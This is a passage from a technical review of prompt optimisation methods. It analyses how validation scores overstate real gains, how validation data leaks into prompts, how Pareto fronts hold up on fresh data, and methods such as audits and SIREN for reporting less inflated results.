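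GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set. At 1,000 calls, this could have been because evaluating each candidate takes a full pass over the validation set, so the runs with 256 items had found only three. Hu and Tang therefore compared runs at 2,250 calls, by which time GEPA had 91 prompts with 16 validation items, 32 with 64 and 9 with 256. For these three sizes, the real gains were 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points on TREC, and 3.7, 1.3 and 0.8 points on Banking77. None of the differences between 16 and 256 items was significant.

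For a fixed budget, then, searching ten times as many prompts roughly made up for choosing among them badly. In the 16-item TREC runs at 1,000 calls, the returned prompt was a poor choice. Hu and Tang scored it, the starting prompt and ten others on the test items, and the best of these twelve beat the returned prompt by 4.9 points on average. Picking the highest of twelve test scores inflates that gap a little, but GEPA's pool also contained prompts they didn't score, some of which may have done better still.

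MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of validation-set size because its candidate instructions hardly depend on the validation set. It drafts a pool of instructions, here 16, and then uses earlier scores to choose which to try next. Runs with 16 and 256 validation items used the same drafts, except for one draft in one run. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, and it was higher with 256 items in all five seeds. The gains measured on the validation set were almost the same, at 12.1 and 11.2 points, so a developer looking only at validation scores would have seen no reason to prefer the larger set.

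On Banking77, MIPROv2 appeared to gain 5.0 points with 16 validation items but actually lost 1.6. With 256 items, it appeared to gain 2.5 points but actually gained 0.1. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 returned the first, which was the starting prompt.

### Starting from a good prompt

A one-sentence prompt is easy to improve. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own instruction, the first round produced 90 to 112% of the final gain, so the other 19 rounds added almost nothing. To imitate a team that starts with a working prompt instead, Hu and Tang restarted both the rewriting loop and GEPA from prompts that earlier runs had produced.

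| Search | Measured gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 validation items, at least five-sixths of the measured improvement was spurious in every row. GEPA's validation score rose by a quarter of the scale on both tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. On TREC, only 5% of the loop's rewrites improved on the previous instruction, so most of the gains it could find were due to chance.

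The rows for the loop average eight seeds. Hu and Tang added the last four after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. But the overstatement was large in both batches of seeds.

### Other small validation sets

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a much smaller overstatement. In their optimiser, GPT-5 rewrites the prompt using feedback on which items its last rewrite fixed and which it broke. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. In the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items, about two-thirds as much.

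The average difference of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 2, judging from the spread of the 17 runs, so it could be mostly chance. Individual runs differed widely. On questions about US hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20 points on validation and 2 on test. On instruction following, the same model gained 14 on validation and 24 on test.

Picking the best score also seems unlikely to have caused the difference. Eight of the runs returned the last prompt, whatever its score, and the overstatement in those runs averaged 4.3 points. It averaged 1.2 points in the nine runs that chose by validation score, where selection would have produced the larger overstatement. The rewriting model also read the validation items from the second round on, which could have raised the scores in both groups.

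Mitra and Mahmud's item-by-item records show why such small sets are so noisy. In the hearsay run, the new prompt fixed seven of the 49 test items and broke six others. The net gain was one item, but because items changed in both directions, its standard error is about 7 points. At the same rate of change, the standard error on this run's 25-item validation set would be about 10 points.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), a GEPA-style search rewrote the prompts for a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Two rewritten versions each got 16 of 24 development items right, one more than the original. On 120 other items, one version scored 59.2%, the other 50.8% and the original 53.3%. The 24 development items were too few to distinguish an improvement from a probable step backwards.

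The 8-point gap is uncertain. The better version scored highest of seven alternatives on those 120 items, which probably inflates its score, and when Ji reran the original, its score changed by about 3 points. But the better version also scored 5 points higher than the original on a second set of 120 items, so at least part of its advantage seems real.

A rising curve of validation scores does not by itself show that the prompts are improving. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) describe an optimiser that always keeps its best prompt and stores the score instead of measuring it again. They prove that the best validation score in such a search can never fall, whatever the rewriting model proposes. They measure final accuracy on separate test items.

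Scoring the prompts again on new items in each round would remove the luck carried over from earlier scores, but it takes more items than many searches have. If a search keeps four prompts and writes three variants of each, the bound derived by Acharya and colleagues requires at least 145 new items per round for a less than 5% chance of losing more than 20 points of true accuracy in that round. Most of the batches they used had fewer items.

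### Prompts that contain the validation items

Overstatement can be far larger when information about the validation items gets into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud did this deliberately on the hearsay task with an earlier version of their optimiser. Accuracy on 64 test items rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when they kept those items out of the search. When they gave the rewriting model the same items as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3% after two rounds of rewriting, about 22 points higher than when the items were kept out.

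In their main experiments, they instructed the rewriting model not to reuse the stories in the items it saw, even with the names changed. They then searched the 19 prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks. Sixteen had none, and the other three shared only stock phrases. This makes word-for-word copying an unlikely explanation for the prompts' validation gains, but the check can't detect paraphrased items.

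Validation data leaks into a prompt most directly through worked examples. Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy of 0.70, and a developer adds five validation items with their answers. If the model copies those five answers, the expected score is 0.715 on a 100-item validation set and 0.79 on a 16-item set, even before any selection among prompts. MO-CAPO avoids this by drawing its worked examples from a separate pool.

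*The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) uses the term "context overfitting" for prompts that look good on the examples or validation queries used to choose them but do worse in deployment. A prompt can overfit to those items without containing them word for word. For example, a retrieval system also fits the prompt to those items when it picks worked examples, reorders them and tries again after a bad score.

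Their extreme case is a system that can choose which items count towards its score. If a prompt gets 30% of questions wrong and the system may pick any 20 of 60 items, their result gives it a more than 99% chance of finding 20 that the prompt answers correctly. The system then gets a perfect score even though the prompt is no better.

### Gains that carried over

A search can produce gains that hold on new data even when the validation set is small. The deep-research agent mentioned earlier had only 24 validation tasks, yet its gains carried over to 500 test tasks on new topics. In Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, GEPA kept most of a 6-point gain in mathematics on new problems. On TREC, Hu and Tang's loops made large real gains even with 16 items.

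Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the same question for hyperparameters, the settings of a training algorithm such as its learning rate. They call it overtuning when a search picks a setting that has a better validation score than an earlier choice but does worse on new data. They reanalysed a large collection of searches and found that the effect was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one it had tried.

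Overtuning is a loss of real performance, so it can be small even where inflation is large. With 16 TREC items, GEPA's validation score was inflated by 14 points, but its prompt was as good as the one it found with 256 items. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, four of the 17 new prompts did worse than the starting prompt on the test items, each by a single item. That is a higher share than in the hyperparameter searches, but one-item differences are too little evidence to show that prompt search is riskier.

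### Why the figures differ so much

Li and Long give a bound that connects several of these results. If scores lie between 0 and 1, and the final prompt carries an amount of information $I$ about the $n$ validation items, the average inflation is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}.$$

If the $K$ candidate prompts are written beforehand, $I$ is at most $\ln K$. With 64 prompts, the error bound is then 36 points for 16 validation items, 18 for 64 and 9 for 256. With 8 prompts and 16 items, it is still 25 points. Leakage can raise $I$ far above $\ln K$, and the bound then allows much larger errors.

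Li and Long tested the formula on Banking77 with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini. They prepared a fixed list of 64 recipes for retrieving worked examples, which is the easiest case, and repeatedly chose the recipe that scored best on a limited number of validation queries. The inflation changed with the numbers of recipes and queries as the formula predicts, although it stayed below the limit.

Validation scores overstate more when a search builds on its own winners than when it chooses from a fixed list. Hu and Tang used their selection model to predict the overstatement for GEPA and MIPROv2 from the number of candidates and the noise in their scores. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. For MIPROv2 with 16 items, the overstatement was smaller than predicted, at 5.5 points against 9.0 on TREC and 6.6 against 7.7 on Banking77. Ties among the candidates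 may explain part of the shortfall on TREC, but the pattern is what one would expect if GEPA's later prompts keep the chance gains of the earlier prompts they build on.

Inflation also depends on how much the prompts really differ in quality. If chance alone decided which prompt scored highest, using sixteen times as many items would cut inflation to a quarter. In the pre-registered runs, it fell to about a quarter on GSM8K and a fifth on Banking77, where the searches found little or no real improvement. On TREC, where they found a large improvement, it fell to about a twelfth. This is plausibly because, with enough items, the searches on TREC more often selected prompts that were really better than ones that scored well by chance.

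This also helps to explain Mitra and Mahmud's mild result. Their validation sets had only 14 to 32 items, but their optimiser generated at most three new prompts per run, while GEPA with 16 items accumulated 91. They also started from short prompts that left room for real improvement on several tasks. A team that starts from a polished prompt, tries a hundred variants and scores them on a few dozen items meets all three conditions that make validation scores overstate more.

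All of these studies select prompts by a single metric. Where several qualities mattered, the researchers combined them into one score. In Mitra and Mahmud's privacy task, for instance, a response counts as correct if its combined score for quality and privacy reaches 0.7. SPLICE can subtract a penalty for long prompts, but Acharya and colleagues set that penalty to zero in every run they report. The figures in this section therefore don't measure the error in a Pareto front over accuracy and diversity.

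Choosing prompts by one metric can also damage a quality that the search doesn't score. Acharya and colleagues took a prompt for rating film reviews and added a rule telling the model to escalate any text containing "film" or "movie". About a quarter of the examples contained one of these words, and obeying the rule on them lowered measured accuracy. When the optimiser could edit the rule, final accuracy was about 10 points higher than when the rule was locked, but a score that also counted obedience to the rule was about 17 points lower. Locking the rule only partly protected obedience, which fell from 96.5% before the search to 66.8% afterwards.

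## What happens to a front on fresh data

A chosen prompt usually scores lower when a team re-tests it on new items. Re-testing a Pareto front can also change how its prompts compare with each other. A prompt that looked like a sensible compromise may turn out worse than its neighbour on every metric.

### Re-scoring the five prompts

Suppose the scores of prompts A to E came from a validation set. C dominates E there, so the team evaluates only the other four on the test set. Feurer and colleagues distinguish three outcomes.

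In the best case, all four prompts stay undominated and keep their order. Their scores may be lower, but A is still the most accurate and D the most diverse.

The prompts can also stay undominated but change order. If C scored 0.57 on accuracy and 0.80 on diversity, and D scored 0.66 and 0.71, both would still be on the front, but a team that had picked D for its diversity would have shipped the less diverse prompt.

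Finally, one member can come to dominate another, as happens with these test scores:

| Prompt | Validation accuracy, diversity | Test accuracy, diversity | On the optimistic front | On the pessimistic front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.20 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.78, 0.45 | 0.69, 0.45 | no | yes |
| C | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.70 | yes | no |
| D | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.58, 0.80 | yes | yes |

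B has lost nine points of accuracy, and C now beats it on both metrics. That makes it unclear which hypervolume to report. Feurer and colleagues propose reporting two. If $P$ is the set of prompts on the validation front, and $x \succ x'$ means that $x$ dominates $x'$ on the test set, the two fronts consist of the prompts in

$$P_{\text{opt}} = \{x \in P : \text{no } x' \in P \text{ has } x' \succ x\}, \qquad P_{\text{pes}} = \{x \in P : \text{no } x' \in P \text{ has } x \succ x'\}.$$

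The optimistic front leaves out B, which C dominates, while the pessimistic front keeps B and leaves out C. With the reference point at (0, 0), the optimistic hypervolume is 0.464 + 0.084 + 0.030 = 0.578, and the pessimistic one is 0.464 + 0.050 + 0.032 = 0.546. The difference, about 0.03, is the approximation gap. The hypervolume of the validation front was 0.612.

The team has to choose a prompt before it sees the test scores. If it wants the most accurate prompt with a diversity of at least 0.4, it picks B, expects an accuracy of 0.78 and gets 0.69. The optimistic hypervolume doesn't count this shortfall because it drops B, which nobody who had seen the test scores would use.

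A search could also exploit the dropping of dominated members by returning every prompt it tried, so that test scores determine the front. In the earlier example of sixteen equally accurate prompts with different costs, this would produce another false front, with an inflated hypervolume.

The approximation gap is a limited measure of overfitting. If every prompt's accuracy fell by 0.10 and diversity stayed the same, the hypervolume would drop from 0.612 to 0.532, but the gap would be zero because no member would dominate another. The gap can also depend on a few answers. If B had scored 0.71 instead of 0.69 on the test set, a difference of two correct answers on 100 items, C would not dominate it and the gap would again be zero.

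### The gap in a real search

Feurer and colleagues measured the gap while tuning the hyperparameters of two classifiers on 1,000 German credit records, split into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The two metrics were precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds). They drew hyperparameter settings at random, and the table gives hypervolumes after 50 to 500 trials.

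| Classifier | Trials | Validation | Optimistic, test | Pessimistic, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
| Random forest | 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| Random forest | 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |
| Linear model | 50 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.002 |
| Linear model | 100 | 0.594 | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.017 |
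| Linear model | 200 | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.013 |
| Linear model | 500 | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.564 | 0.028 |

The validation hypervolume can't fall as the search continues, because a new setting joins the front only if no earlier one dominates it. This guarantee doesn't extend to the test data. Between 200 and 500 trials, the random forest's validation hypervolume rose from 0.643 to 0.656, while its pessimistic test hypervolume fell from 0.606 to 0.572. Its optimistic test hypervolume rose, so the longer search found some better settings but also added worse ones to the front. For the linear model, both test hypervolumes fell.

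The two hypervolumes can also be used to compare search methods or models cautiously, by counting one as better if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, the linear model is better after 50 trials, the random forest is better after 200, and the comparison is undecided after 500. Feurer and colleagues also call it undecided after 100 trials, but by their figures (0.597 against 0.580) the random forest is better there.

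One front can have a clearly larger hypervolume than another without dominating every point on it. After 200 trials, the random forest's front still didn't dominate some settings of the linear model.

These results show that the gap occurs, but give little indication of how large it usually is. Feurer and colleagues chose this dataset partly because it is small and gives variable results. Only about 60 of the 200 test records are positive, so a recall of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points. Feurer and colleagues left it to future work to repeat the experiment on many datasets.

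### Simulating the user's choice

The pessimistic front is a deliberately unfavourable reading, because it removes C even though many users would have picked C. Noisy R2, the corrected version of R2 that Branke proposed, instead simulates what users would choose:

1. Draw a preference at random, such as a weight on accuracy.
2. Find the front member that suits this preference best according to the validation scores.
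3. Work out how well that member satisfies the preference according to its test scores.
4. Repeat for many preferences and average the results.

If each preference is a Chebyshev distance $d_w$ with weight $w$ on accuracy, and $M$ is the number of preferences drawn, this gives

$$\text{nR2} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d_{w_i}\big(x_i;\ \text{test}\big), \qquad x_i = \arg\min_{x \in P}\ d_{w_i}\big(x;\ \text{validation}\big).$$

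Lower values are better. (Branke defines the measure with true scores, but for prompts a developer has only test scores to stand in for them.)

A user with the earlier ideal point and a weight of 0.7 on accuracy picks B, whose distance from that point is 0.105 on the validation scores. On the test scores, B's distance is 0.147 and C's is 0.140, so B is much worse than the user expected and slightly worse than C.

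Averaged over all weights from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.072 on the validation scores, while the noisy R2 is 0.086. The average would have been 0.082 if users could have chosen prompts by their test scores. Choosing the wrong prompt therefore accounts for less than a third of the 0.014 increase. The rest comes from prompts scoring worse on the test set than on the validation set, which the approximation gap can miss.

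The result depends on the preferences the evaluator assumes. With weighted sums, no user would pick B from the validation scores, so B's nine-point loss wouldn't count. Branke therefore requires a realistic distribution of preferences before the measure is used. Branke also notes that a search can improve its noisy R2 by leaving out a member whose scores are very uncertain, even if that member looks undominated.

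Thresholds also need to be checked on the test set. If the team requires a diversity of at least 0.72, C just passes on the validation set but fails on the test set, where its diversity is 0.70. Feurer and colleagues cite earlier work that tuned a classifier under a limit on its running time and assigned an error of 100% to any final choice that exceeded the limit.

### How MO-CAPO's fronts held up

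Büssing and colleagues applied both measures to their fronts of prompts. They computed noisy R2 from Chebyshev distances for 500 random preferences. MO-CAPO beat the NSGA-II baseline on noisy R2 in 8 of the 12 model-task pairs. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds for two of the four tasks.

| Task | Model | Starting prompts | NSGA-II baseline | MO-CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
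| Subj | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 0.098 ± 0.008 | 0.095 ± 0.009 |
| Subj | Mistral-3.2-24B | 0.383 ± 0.071 | 0.130 ± 0.024 | 0.129 ± 0.026 |
| Subj | Qwen3-30B | 0.264 ± 0.061 | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.106 ± 0.005 |
| MBPP | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.429 ± 0.035 | 0.306 ± 0.011 | 0.144 ± 0.120 |
| MBPP | Mistral-3.2-24B | 0.196 ± 0.068 | 0.092 ± 0.010 | 0.107 ± 0.044 |
| MBPP | Qwen3-30B | 0.380 ± 0.039 | 0.144 ± 0.046 | 0.165 ± 0.027 |

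Both searches clearly improved on the starting prompts, but the difference between them is much less certain. On Subj, MO-CAPO's lead is at most 0.005, which is smaller than the variation between seeds. Its one large lead, on MBPP with GPT-OSS-120B, comes with a standard deviation of 0.120. If the two methods were equally good, MO-CAPO would still win at least 8 of 12 comparisons about 19% of the time.

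The stricter comparison of hypervolumes also favours MO-CAPO. Its pessimistic hypervolume exceeded the baseline's optimistic one in five pairs, the reverse happened in one, and the remaining six were undecided. In 5 of the 36 individual runs, MO-CAPO's whole pessimistic front dominated the baseline's optimistic front, and the reverse happened in one run. Büssing and colleagues consider these criteria more conservative than noisy R2. Together, the results make it likely that MO-CAPO is at least as good as the baseline after the full budget, though there is stronger evidence that it reaches that level sooner.

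Most of the approximation gaps were small. With Qwen3-30B, MO-CAPO's average gap was 0.004 on GSM8K and 0.005 on Subj, about 1% or less of the optimistic hypervolume. The gaps were larger on AG News and, for MO-CAPO, on MBPP. On AG News, optimisation gained little over the starting prompts, so many candidates probably had similar accuracy. Small errors can then change which candidates dominate others, as in the false-front example.

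An average over three runs can hide a bad one. With GPT-OSS-120B on GSM8K, the baseline's gap averaged 0.053 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.092. Since a gap can't be negative, two of the runs must have had almost no gap and the third a gap of about 0.16. Developers usually run a search once, so they could get a run like the third, and three runs are too few to estimate how often that happens.

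The small gaps also partly reflect the choice of metrics. A prompt's cost hardly changes from one sample of items to another, so a member becomes dominated mainly when a cheaper one matches or exceeds its accuracy. In the credit experiment, both metrics were noisy. A front over accuracy and diversity is closer to that case, so its gaps may be larger than MO-CAPO's.

How far apart the members are matters too. On Subj with Mistral, Büssing and colleagues print three prompts from one front:

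| Prompt | Test accuracy | Cost in dollars per million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Long instruction, three worked examples | 89.0% | 26.62 |
| Shorter instruction, one example | 76.2% | 14.35 |
| One sentence, no examples | 64.0% | 9.35 |

With 500 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points or less, so this trade-off is real. The two prompts they print for MBPP with Qwen3-30B show no such trade-off. With the first, the model passes 37.9% of the tests at a cost of 46.63 dollars, and with the second it passes 35.3% at 52.65 dollars. The less accurate prompt has a shorter input but costs more because the model writes longer answers to it. The two may come from different runs, but a team that saw both sets of test scores would have no reason to use the second.

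On 300 validation items, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to detect the 12-point steps on the Subj front, but not to rank prompts that are a point or two apart. The paper's plots of fronts across runs don't show these ranking errors, because they include only the prompts that remain undominated on the test set.

### When a measured front approximates the true one

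In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) compared the front measured on a sample with the true front. They found that approximation between the two holds in only one direction.

Suppose every candidate's measured score on every metric is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Take any candidate $x^*$ on the true front. Either it is on the measured front as well, or some member $\hat{x}$ of the measured front dominates it there. In both cases the measured front has a member whose measured scores are at least as high as those of $x^*$. Allowing for an error of $\varepsilon$ in each of the two scores,

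$$\mu_j(\hat{x}) \ \ge\ \mu_j(x^*) - 2\varepsilon \quad \text{for every metric } j.$$

So the measured front contains a good substitute for every truly optimal candidate. With the 12.7-point margin calculated earlier for 200 fixed prompts and 300 items, the substitute could at worst be 25 points worse on each metric, and this limit shrinks with more data.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the measured front can contain members that are far from anything on the true front. Súkeník and Lampert prove this with an example in which the labels are coin flips. A classifier divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments and predicts one label in each. The two metrics, both to be minimised, are its error rate and the number of times its prediction changes along the interval. Every classifier is wrong half the time on new data, so the best ones never change their prediction. On a sample, however,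 each extra change lets the classifier fit a few more labels. The measured front therefore includes increasingly complicated classifiers that are no more accurate on new data.

Their error rates are close to the best possible, as the bound requires, but their complexity can be arbitrarily far from optimal. The false front of equally accurate prompts is the same problem, with cost in place of complexity.

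Súkeník and Lampert prove the reverse direction under an extra condition, which they call ray completeness. With two losses, such as error and cost, every ratio between them must occur somewhere on the true front, so the front has to run from zero cost to zero error. They don't expect most real problems to meet this condition, and a finite set of prompts can't, because it offers only a finite number of ratios. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some fronts may be reliable without it.

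The theory gives a stronger guarantee when a team already knows its preferences and can combine the metrics into one number. The candidate with the best measured value then also has a nearly optimal true value. Once the margin covers all candidates, this holds for every choice of weights at once, so trying many weights doesn't weaken the guarantee. This helps explain how a front can have a good noisy R2 even if it contains false members. However, the guarantee covers only the combined number, and the individual metrics can still be far off.

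Most other results also concern combined metrics. *AutoBalance* (2022) proves that tuning on validation data gives approximately Pareto-optimal models for all weights, provided that the training algorithm is stable and the validation set is larger than both the number of objectives and the effective dimension of what is being tuned. That suits a handful of numerical settings better than a search over free text. For Chebyshev objectives, the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) gives the optimal sample size as roughly

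$$\frac{v+m}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the class of models is, $m$ is the number of objectives and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. An extra objective adds little to the data required, but halving the error quadruples it. The survey describes generalisation as relatively underexplored, and *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) likewise finds little formal work on how well such methods estimate the true Pareto set.

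### A front between accuracy and calibration

*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) shows how little of a front may survive when the validation set is small and the scoring changes. Rasmussen and Qin classified sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, such as methods or results. They wanted prompts that made a language model both accurate and well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. They used AlphaEvolve to write 29 prompts and scored them all with BioMistral-7B on the same 100 sentences from the dataset's test split. The scoring program sometimes left out the first token of a label.

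In the main study, Rasmussen and Qin tested two prompts from the resulting front, one selected for calibration and the other for accuracy. They ran both on 2,000 sentences with three models and a corrected scoring program. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so lower is better.

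They also compared two ways of turning the model's output into confidence. Summed scoring adds the log-probabilities of a label's tokens. Mean scoring divides that sum by the number of tokens, which ranges from three to five. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, for the models at 16-bit precision.

| Model | Scoring | Prompt selected for calibration | Prompt selected for accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
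| BioMistral | summed | 0.632, 0.117 | 0.695, 0.104 | accuracy prompt dominates |
| BioMistral | mean | 0.635, 0.259 | 0.697, 0.296 | trade-off |
| Mistral Instruct | summed | 0.691, 0.270 | 0.667, 0.211 | trade-off, with the roles reversed |
| Mistral Instruct | mean | 0.694, 0.041 | 0.664, 0.157 | calibration prompt dominates |
| Mistral base | summed | 0.361, 0.159 | 0.532, 0.063 | accuracy prompt dominates |
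| Mistral base | mean | 0.304, 0.055 | 0.487, 0.183 | trade-off |

With BioMistral, the model used in the search, the prompt selected for accuracy was better on both metrics under summed scoring, but the trade-off returned under mean scoring. With Mistral Instruct, the prompt selected for calibration was more accurate under both scoring rules.

Part of the reason may be that mean scoring makes every prediction less confident, because dividing by the number of tokens shrinks the differences between the labels' scores. That helps an overconfident model and hurts one whose confidence was about right. Rasmussen and Qin didn't adjust the confidence separately for each scoring rule, so they can't tell whether the reversals would remain after that correction.

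The small selection set alone could have produced a false trade-off. Dividing 100 sentences into 15 groups to compute ECE leaves fewer than seven per group on average. Even 200 sentences were too few to rank these prompts reliably. On a separate test sample of that size, again with summed scoring, the calibration prompt had the lower ECE at two of the three numerical precisions tested, but on 2,000 sentences the accuracy prompt had the lower ECE at all three. The faulty scoring program could also have put the wrong prompts on the front, and the study can't separate its effect from chance in the selection of the 100 sentences.

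Some of the trade-off also comes from the choice of metric. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes and rewards both accuracy and calibration. The accuracy prompt gave BioMistral a better negative log-likelihood under both scoring rules and at all three precisions, so a team using that metric instead of ECE would have had no trade-off.

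## Choosing and reporting with less inflation

A team wants its scores to help it choose a good prompt and to estimate accurately how well that prompt performs. A method that improves one may not improve the other. If the team subtracts 8 points from every validation score, the chosen prompt's score may become accurate, but the team will still choose the same prompt.

Berman and colleagues studied the two aims in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. When the options were equal or similar, cross-fitting was the best way to remove the bias from the winner's reported value. It involves choosing on one half of the data, scoring the winner on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. To minimise regret (the performance lost by not picking the best option), they recommend uncorrected averages whenever the options differ. Regret depends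 only on which option wins, and uncorrected averages use all the data to decide that. A team can therefore choose with its whole validation set and obtain the value it reports separately.

### Getting an honest number

The simplest way to get an uninflated score is to use a test set only once. Because the prompt was chosen without these items, its score on them is right on average, and the ordinary standard error applies, which is about 2 points for an accuracy of 0.70 on 500 items. If the team instead scores sixteen equally good prompts on the 500 items and reports the best, the reported score is again inflated, by up to 3.6 points.

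Teams with few labelled items may not be able to spare 500, so Hu and Tang tested how well a small audit works. They scored a loop's starting prompt and the prompt it had reached after 19 rounds on items the loop had never used for selection. They then compared the measured gain with the gain on 300 other items. Each cell in the table gives the average bias and then the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points.

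| Validation items in the loop | Validation scores | Validation scores, shrunk | 16-item audit | 64-item audit | 128-item audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 / 15.5 | +0.7 / 10.7 | 0.0 / 10.7 | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 4.4 |
| 64 | +6.1 / 9.0 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −0.3 / 11.9 | −0.1 / 6.3 | −0.1 / 4.9 |
| 256 | +1.8 / 4.7 | −1.4 / 5.3 | +0.1 / 12.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

For loops with 16 validation items, a 64-item audit removes the average bias and cuts the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It takes 128 evaluations (64 for each of the two prompts), a tenth of the 1,280 such a loop uses to score rewrites. But the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so the typical error is nearly as large as the gain. Some of the error comes from the 300 reference items. Allowing for that, the figures imply that an audit needs over 400 items to bring the typical error down to 2 points.

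The last row shows that an unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. With 256 validation items, the loop's own slightly inflated figure was closer to the truth than the figure from a 64-item audit.

### SIREN

An audit measures one prompt, whereas Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, aim to measure how well a search performs at a given budget, including the final choice of prompt. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished and needs a pool of items that the search didn't use.

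1. The team freezes the shortlist of prompts that the search kept.
2. The program splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. It averages each prompt's score $s_k$ on the scoring half and turns the averages into weights, $q_k = e^{s_k/\tau} / \sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the leader.
4. It multiplies each prompt's held-out score by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the expected score of a rule that picks one prompt at random with those probabilities.
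5. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the sums.
6. For the confidence interval, it works out how much each item moved the estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It multiplies these contributions by random draws from a normal distribution, adds them up, and does this 2,000 times. The spread of the totals shows how much the estimate would vary with other items, so there is no need to rerun the search.

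The selection is soft because hard selection, which picks the top scorer, can flip on a single item when two prompts are nearly tied, and the mathematics behind the interval isn't valid with such jumps. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with hard selection, and 93.7 to 96.0% of the time with soft selection.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They ran random search and DSPy, a library of prompt optimisers, on eleven open-weight models with four search budgets. Each row of the table averages the difference from their target, in points, over 44 combinations of model and budget.

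| Subject and search | Best score on the whole pool | Best on one half, scored on the other | The same, averaged over ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

On Math with random search, the naively reported best score appears to be 3.1 points too high. However, the target it is compared with is the value that SIREN's own soft rule gives when averaged over 100,000 splits of the same scores, so SIREN with ten splits was almost certain to come close to it.

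The soft rule also gives prompts almost equal weights in the experiments, because $\tau = 1$ and scores lie between 0 and 1. With five prompts whose true accuracies are 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.32, the best gets a weight of 21% and the worst 19%, and the target is 0.361. An accurate report that the best prompt scores 0.40 would therefore count as 3.9 points too high.

The column for ten splits lets us roughly separate the effect of the choice of target from inflation. In that column, the program picks the top scorer outright but scores it on held-out items, so its excess of 2.25 points comes from the choice of target. That leaves about 0.8 of the 3.06 points for inflation. The same subtraction gives 0.7 to 0.9 points in the other rows. These estimates are slightly too high, because choosing on the whole pool finds somewhat better prompts than choosing on half of it.

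Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences for the hard-selection methods aren't pure estimation error. They also report that, on Math with random search, the naive figure matched the target on whether tuning beat the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases, against 42 for SIREN. That comparison also depends on the target, and a team that ships the top prompt has little use for the average of the shortlist. SIREN is better suited to comparing searches or budgets, provided $\tau$ is small enough for the soft rule to resemble what the team would do.

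### Spending evaluations to choose better

A team can choose better by scoring each prompt on more items or by scoring more prompts. In Hu and Tang's optimiser experiments, a larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC, but GEPA did as well with a small set and ten times as many prompts.

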